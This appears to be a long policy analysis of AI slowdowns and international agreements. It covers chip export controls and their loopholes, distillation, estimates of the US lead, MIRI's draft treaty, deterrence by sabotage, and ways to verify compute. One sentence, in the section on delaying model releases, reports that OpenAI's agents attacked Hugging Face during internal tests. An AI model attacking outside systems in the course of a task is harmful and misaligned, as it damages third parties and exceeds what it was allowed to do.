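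Chinese companies have found ways around these controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, in some cases after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. But renting chips abroad has been the largest loophole, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

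The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the rental loophole in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules itself. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in Asia then had spare capacity and that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had fewer chips. These are early signs, and a delayed release does not show how much the company's research has slowed. There is better evidence that enforcement can work: Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

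Amodei supports three further bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, and Amodei published the September essay while the company was preparing to go public. These are reasons to check the company's figures against outside ones, though several independent estimates of the lead are close to Anthropic's.

### Keeping the lead by preventing copying

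Chinese companies also save time by copying, through distillation and other methods. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The article also reports how much copying helped one small DeepSeek model, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model.

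Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but they may also reduce the company's revenue by 5 to 7%. Anthropic does not expect the defences to hold permanently.

Coding in particular gives good reason for doubt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and each action the model takes, such as editing a file or running a test. A Chinese laboratory can train on the code and actions without the hidden reasoning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement and cyberattacks.

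### Estimates of the American lead

How long democracies could slow down depends first on how far ahead they are. Published figures differ partly because researchers measure different things.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the most transparent method. CAISI inferred each model's ability from the tasks it solved, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked only about two months behind.

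Other researchers have found the same pattern. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, with results on private ones. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Ihle suggests that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has compared open-weight models with closed ones. The figure Caixin Global (2026) gives from Stanford University's AI Index is a difference in scores, not a number of months.

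| What the estimate compares | Lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models on an index of many tests, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on government tests | 8 months | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 and the best models, by DeepSeek's account | 3 to 6 months | CFR |
| Chinese and American models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | Hindustan Times |
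| Chinese and American models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | Hindustan Times |
| Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| Top American and Chinese models' scores | 2.7% | Caixin Global |

Most of these estimates count from a model's release date. American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of seven. Eight months is therefore a reasonable central figure, though the true lead could easily be two or three months longer or shorter.

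The gap in a particular skill can also be larger than the average gap, as it is for Kimi K3 on cyber tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

In May, Anthropic described two scenarios for how large the American lead over China could be in 2028. In the favourable one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the unfavourable one, the United States does neither, and China stays only a few months behind. Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations of what policy could achieve and does not say how likely either is.

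### How long a slowdown could last

Suppose members lead by L months of progress at today's pace. Each month, outsiders advance by r months' worth of progress and members by s. The lead then shrinks by r − s each month and is gone after L/(r − s) months.

If members start eight months ahead and slow to half pace (s = 0.5) while outsiders continue at full pace (r = 1), the lead lasts 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 months. Members make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so safety researchers gain eight extra months. At three-quarters pace the lead lasts 32 months, but researchers gain only a quarter of a month in each of them, so the total is again eight. If outsiders keep their pace, the extra time can never exceed the original lead.

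Amodei recognises this limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the September essay as saying that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and an eight-month lead is too short for that. The United States would need either the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario or for China to slow down when it does.

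China might slow down without meaning to, because it would have less to copy. If half of China's progress came from following American companies, halving the American pace would reduce China's to 0.75. The lead would then last 8/0.25 = 32 months and give safety researchers 16 extra months.

Members would be reckless to wait until their lead was gone before returning to full speed. Suppose they want to stay at least three months ahead and need two months to notice the danger and speed up. In the first case, they can give up five months of their lead, which takes ten months at half pace, so they must decide to speed up after eight months. The table shows other cases with the same margin and delay, all with members at half pace.

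| Case | Lead gone after | Members must decide to speed up after | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 8 months, outsiders at full pace (r = 1) | 16 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Lead of 8 months, outsiders slowed by having less to copy (r = 0.75) | 32 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| Lead of 8 months, outsiders speed up (r = 1.25) | 11 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Lead of 18 months, outsiders at full pace (r = 1) | 36 months | 28 months | 15 months |

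The last column shows how much time had been gained when members returned to full speed. Under these rules, even the optimistic assumption about copying gives slightly less than the year that Amodei regards as useful.

### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that followers benefit somewhat more than this in total, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that already work, and steal secrets.

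The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a limit on compute would shorten the American lead. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. American companies that permanently used half as much compute as they otherwise would might lose about three months of their lead, once. A fixed ceiling would be more dangerous, because China's compute could keep growing towards it, and members would lose another three months or so each time China's total doubled.

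Companies could also wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead little or not at all, since Chinese laboratories would have to wait that much longer for new models to copy. But models inside the companies would keep improving just as fast. A later public release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own tests.

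Evidence that China benefits from copying does not establish how fast it could advance without copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. Zhang reportedly thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. If other Chinese companies stop copying, either for the same reason or because American defences force them to, China could fall behind at first and then depend less on American progress.

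Preventing distillation and slowing down therefore work against each other to some extent. Suppose the defences succeed and the lead grows to 13 months, but China then keeps its full pace whatever American companies do. If those companies work at half pace, the lead would last 26 months, compared with 32 months if China goes on copying. If members keep a three-month margin, they must be back at full speed after 20 months in both cases. Cutting off copying would still leave more room for mistakes because the lead would be bigger, but it would not make a slowdown much longer.

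### What the model leaves out

The rate r is the most important unknown, and no one has observed it under a slowdown, because the leading American companies have never slowed down together. It may also change over time. If members limit the use of AI in AI research while Chinese laboratories use it freely, r could rise well above 1. China's shortage of chips would hold r down, but nobody knows by how much once better methods let laboratories do more with each chip.

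Members would also struggle to set their own pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes a rule to advance at half pace hard to write and even harder to enforce. The two months allowed for noticing and resuming are also a guess. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May, so it can assess a public model quickly, but a model that a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army kept secret could go unnoticed for much longer.

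The model also measures progress in AI, not power. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the American lead too little to matter. But it also describes a Chinese strategy in which China accepts having AI models that are a year or two behind and puts them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. If that works, China could gain a military advantage while America kept its lead in models, with or without a slowdown.

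The size of the safety margin is a political choice, and the three months used here is not the only defensible figure. People in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead, but none could tell her how far would be enough. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because many Americans judge the race by China's electricity supply or its number of engineers as well as by its models. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

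Amodei does not give a margin either. He argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But he fears a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months, so on his timetable American companies would have to start slowing down with roughly the lead they have now.

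## Proposed treaties that restrict AI in non-member states

Amodei's plan would deny China chips but let it train whatever it could with the chips it had. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, would restrict training in every state, including those that never signed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and stops non-members from pursuing it.

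MIRI agrees with critics of partial rules that a non-member state is dangerous if it keeps developing AI. The critics conclude that no state should stop, but MIRI wants members to make non-members stop too. Members would give up far more under this agreement than under Amodei's plan, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead.

### Limits on training, chips and research

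The MIRI draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft bases its limits on operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

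The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

Members would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, they would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to be exempt from registration could therefore break the main limit only very slowly with present methods.

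Because better methods would make the limits too generous, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on faster AI chips. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish such research. In a post about non-member states, MIRI explains that these bans would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-member's laboratory to do prohibited work would risk arrest. Members would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, much as an international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

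### How members would treat outsiders

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-member states, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, although members could ban that too.

Members would get access to chips and could keep running existing models under supervision. Poorer members would also get technical help and the use of other members' clusters. The United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring. Non-members would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services.

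If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, the draft would allow members to take "protective actions". They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. A member that acted would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. The draft prohibits annexation and regime change. Members could take the same measures against a state that had withdrawn, which would have to give up its large clusters as it left.

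### The dangers MIRI concedes

MIRI accepts that partial membership could make matters worse, because the most cautious states would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. That would raise the odds of war or extinction and force members into more invasive countermeasures. If the leading country stopped alone, the second-place country would catch up and continue. Scher and colleagues estimate the delay at about six months if only the United States paused. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to restrain other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

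Researchers could also leave for countries without restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A few defectors could therefore help a non-member state a great deal, though it would still need chips. Member states might also secretly move their own research abroad, which would destroy trust within the coalition.

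Members would need to monitor every non-member state, even those that pose no threat. This work would be heaviest at the start, when there were many non-members and few members to share it, and hardest for small countries with little intelligence capacity. Companies in non-member states could meanwhile undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments against membership.

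A non-member state might race to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it. Members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the treaty and join the race. This is the danger the critics describe, and MIRI's answer depends on ensuring that non-member states have too few chips to try.

### Who makes the chips

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough for a few governments to control. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Those plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron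 in the United States.

Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan treat the proposed agreement as it treats the NPT. It has not joined the NPT but says it obeys the treaty's principles, and it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for another country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips also wear out and become obsolete within a few years, so an outsider's existing stock would lose much of its value. China would be an exception if it stayed out, because it already makes some notable AI chips and is trying to reproduce every stage of the supply chain. An embargo could cripple a small outsider but would only slow China down,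 as American export controls already do.

### How long denying chips would hold

A non-member state cut off from new chips could still find better ways to use its old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, and Scher and colleagues assume three.

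If methods become g times as efficient each year, a result that needs C operations now will need C/gᵗ after t years. The table shows this calculation for a result that needs 10²⁵ operations today, which is ten times MIRI's limit.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the result fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
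| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to produce that result with today's methods. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, they could do it in less than seven months, and nobody would have to register them. With threefold annual gains, they would still need more than two years. MIRI's limits on chips might therefore remain effective for several years or become obsolete almost at once, depending on the rate of these gains, which researchers know only roughly.

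A larger model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under MIRI's limit in about two and a half years if the annual efficiency gain is sixfold, or a little over four years if it is threefold. An outsider could then reproduce a current model within that limit, though superintelligence may need far more compute. But members would not be advancing, so an outsider that caught up could then overtake them.

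An outsider short of chips would probably improve its methods more slowly than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. A developer that could train only small models would have gained much less from either. Laboratories also need chips to test new ideas.

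A rough calculation gives an idea of how much an embargo could slow China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Suppose an embargo froze China's compute while its methods kept becoming more efficient, and each doubling of compute or efficiency added the same amount of capability. China would then advance at 53% of its former pace if efficiency grew sixfold a year, and at 30% if it grew twofold. If China started eight months behind and the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in 15 to 27 months.

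That is much longer than the six months MIRI gives for an American pause without an embargo, but far shorter than the decades MIRI may want. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips would shorten it. A shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen it, as would having no new American models to copy. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI warned in Persuasion that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Members could lower the thresholds as methods improved, but they would then have to find and supervise ever smaller groups of chips. To last for decades, the agreement would have to stop most research on better methods in every country, and such research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

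### An agreement led by middle powers

Middle powers are countries too weak to win an AI race but rich enough, together, to put pressure on those that might. In 2025 ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

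Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. As an outsider crossed agreed red lines, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to attack in self-defence. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. The hope is that each superpower would eventually join for fear of being the last one left outside.

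Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the proposal for its honesty about what this would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he sees "no way" that the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Recent experience supports him. When the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions.

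Middle powers have leverage because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against their neighbours, and Washington could pressure each member separately. The United States also has the largest stock of AI chips, which would keep working for several years after an embargo began. If its leaders thought superintelligence was only two or three years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to build it first.

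### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit. They rely instead on deterrence. A government that saw a rival about to dominate the world through AI, or about to lose control of it, would sabotage the rival's project before it was complete. If every government expected this, none would attempt such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

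Sabotage could begin with spies reading developers' messages. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly corrupt a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would follow, and then missile strikes. Data centres are hard to protect, since a hypersonic missile can hit anything above ground and an underground site might take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and hope China will help track the chips.

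If they are right, a state that slows down is less exposed than critics suppose, because it can damage another state's AI without having the best AI itself. It could hold the threat of sabotage in reserve, alongside its nuclear weapons. The threat would weaken if a non-member's AI became good enough to defend that state's networks, so members that fell too far behind could not rely on it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the theory on a scenario in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The theory requires all three, and multiplying the estimates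 gives a probability of about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgement.

Delaney's doubts about the second step are especially relevant to non-member states. No single event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, so the leader could add computing power gradually without ever provoking an attack. China might also hope to catch up by copying and decide that sabotage is not worth the risk.

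### If the United States or China stays out

The three approaches depend on different states, and each has trouble with a superpower that refuses to cooperate.

| | MIRI's draft | Middle-power agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The United States, China and the main chipmaking states | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | Rivals able to disable each other's AI projects |
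| United States outside | Fails, because the leader keeps most of the chips and carries on | Members try to isolate it, at great cost to themselves | China or Russia threatens its data centres |
| China outside | Gains perhaps one to two years through chip controls | Members try to isolate it, with more American sympathy | The United States threatens its data centres |
| Small state outside | Chip denial and sanctions probably suffice | Trade restrictions probably suffice | A larger power could disable its project |

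Scher and colleagues recognise that their plan needs both the United States and China. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave control to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and let a majority order an inspection. The later draft starts with a council of only the United States and China and lets each veto any decision. This makes the treaty more attractive to both, but it also lets either block a special inspection of its own territory.

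### Whether enforcement could start a war

Members of the coalition proposed in MIRI's draft treaty would promise not to treat a protective action as aggression, but the most likely targets are non-member states, which would not have made that promise. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to armed attacks. Few governments would accept that training an AI model is an armed attack.

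Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China, Russia or the United States would be far more dangerous, and Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. The threat of force is therefore least credible against the non-member states that could do the most harm.

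MIRI replies that strikes are a last resort and that a clear threat makes them less likely to be necessary. This is reasonable for small states, which would probably give in to sanctions or run out of chips. But the draft offers no way to make enforcement against a nuclear power certain while keeping the risk of war low. The form of deterrence proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that it threatens military escalation and would probably slow AI progress instead of stopping it permanently.

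### Whether the great powers would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then, Trump has rejected even a slowdown, and the Chinese government has dismissed the idea as fearmongering. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence.

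In August 2026, Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* used the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to argue that an AI treaty would fail. Five states had nuclear weapons when the NPT began, and four more have acquired them since. The paper argues that most American allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, not because they had signed a treaty.

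MIRI would defend the NPT by arguing that it kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but this does little to support MIRI's own proposal. MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the NPT has, yet it insists that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", a standard the NPT has failed to meet four times.

Other writers question whether signing would be against a great power's interests. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, so rivals have reason to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. These arguments depend on what leaders believe, because they have little reason to want to build superintelligence first if they think it would probably escape human control, but every reason to race if they expect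 to control it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Public opinion could therefore push an American government towards a treaty, especially after a serious accident, but it would have much less influence in Beijing.

### Whether China's institutions would enforce it

Even if the Chinese government signed a treaty in good faith, local officials might not cooperate. The Communist Party rewards them for growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off air-quality monitors to protect their factories. These practices declined only after the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials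 in a province with a leading AI laboratory would have a similar motive to hide chips or delay an inspection.

Dodge and Hochberg fear that the Party itself would prevent enforcement. MIRI's draft does not depend on independent Chinese regulators, because American inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run in person and American intelligence agencies would make their own checks. China already admits international inspectors to some civil nuclear sites, where they work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party. Data centres with military uses would be much more sensitive than these nuclear sites, and the draft allows less intrusive inspections there, although cheating would matter most in those data centres.

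China's incentives may also change. It has a strong reason to keep an agreement that supplies foreign chips and chipmaking machines while it needs them, but the threat of losing them will no longer hold it to the treaty once it can make its own. The draft tries to prevent this by letting the United States veto sales of chipmaking equipment to China even while both are members. China's government might see the veto as a demand to stay dependent on its rival and refuse to sign.

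## What a partial AI agreement would need

If China stays outside an agreement and the members cannot force it to join, they have to make their own restraint safe. Drafters can do little about whether an outsider can turn better AI into military power, which is the third step of the exposure claim. They have more influence over how much capability members give up under the rule, whether a state that leaves can gain by racing, what else protects members, and how fast members can recover. Every safeguard has drawbacks, and several weaken the rule they are meant to protect.

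### Leaving defensive work free

The first step of the claim is that a rule takes capability from its members. It takes less if it leaves them free to do the work they need for their own defence. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a design of this kind in August 2026. Governments would decide which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold could keep its chips running, but would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work, to defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to serving customers.

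IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and estimated that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months. Members of a partial agreement that stopped improving their tools for finding and repairing software flaws would soon struggle to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

But a model that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Military advisers to the League of Nations faced a similar problem with poison gas in 1920. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that they thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question and wanted research to continue so that armies could protect themselves. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but members kept their defences and remained free to develop, make and stockpile the weapons.

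An exemption for AI safety work could also grow, because companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety took 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. An exemption of that size would leave most research under the limits, but evaluators would have to check each project's label.

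### Checking one another

Members will not keep limits for long if they suspect one another of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could probably circumvent the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on people disclosing what they know.

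*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, although Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI.

Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that every device could contain a security processor from each bloc and lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take random devices apart. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

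Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train one model together.

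*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) highly rates a method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The paper also rates physical inspections highly, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers with serial-number stickers and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

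### Watching an outsider that refuses inspection

The fifth step of the exposure claim is that members cannot recover in time. Whether they can depends on how early they notice an outsider's progress. An outsider can refuse all of these six checks except intelligence gathering, the only one that Baker and colleagues say may be feasible without the other side's cooperation.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The cooling equipment needed at that scale looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

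The table shows what sites of different sizes could do. It uses the rate behind MIRI's limits, at which 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in a week, and assumes that large sites are as efficient as small ones.

| H100 chips | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 16 weeks | 31 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 11 days | 3 years |
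| 10,000 | Usually | 27 hours | 16 weeks |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 11 days |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two weeks, but it would need about three years for a run of 10²⁶. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

Sites are harder to find when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. This million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

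In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could hide 100,000 chips on the seabed. The state could probably power and cool them, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and engineers have to fix many such faults by hand. The site would be easiest to spot during construction, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise a data center as a factory.

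Members also can't learn much about research from chip counts and satellite images. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted every copy. Members might get months of warning about a new data centre but almost none about a better method. Even the warning about a data centre would require costly spying, which the outsider would resent.

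### How older treaties released their members

A trigger clause can relax members' limits once they know that an outsider is catching up, giving them a legal way to recover. The 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells had a very sweeping one. The declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another and stopped binding them when a non-party joined either side (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* reports that 27 countries signed, but Britain joined only in August 1907 (FCDO, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907).

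This clause meant that no party had to refrain from using gas shells against an outsider, but it made the rule fragile, because an outsider with no gas could release every country in the war from the rule by joining the fighting. The United States never joined the declaration, so it lapsed at the latest when the Americans entered the First World War in April 1917. Both sides had already been using gas for well over a year, so the clause did not cause the rule's failure. Older customary rules against poison, which lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* identifies as the declaration's basis, did not depend on the clause.

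The Geneva Protocol of 1925 allowed a narrower release from its obligations. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", and many added reservations. According to NTI, France's 1926 reservation freed it from the Protocol towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. A violation therefore freed the victim from its obligations to the violator but left the Protocol in force between everyone else.

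The reservations turned a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* lists 23 countries that still hold reservations, including China, India, Israel and the United States. The right to reply in kind also gave governments a reason to stockpile gas. The later conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban those weapons with the words "never under any circumstances", which Zanders contrasts with the Protocol's wording. These rules are stronger, but they continue to bind members whatever an outsider does.

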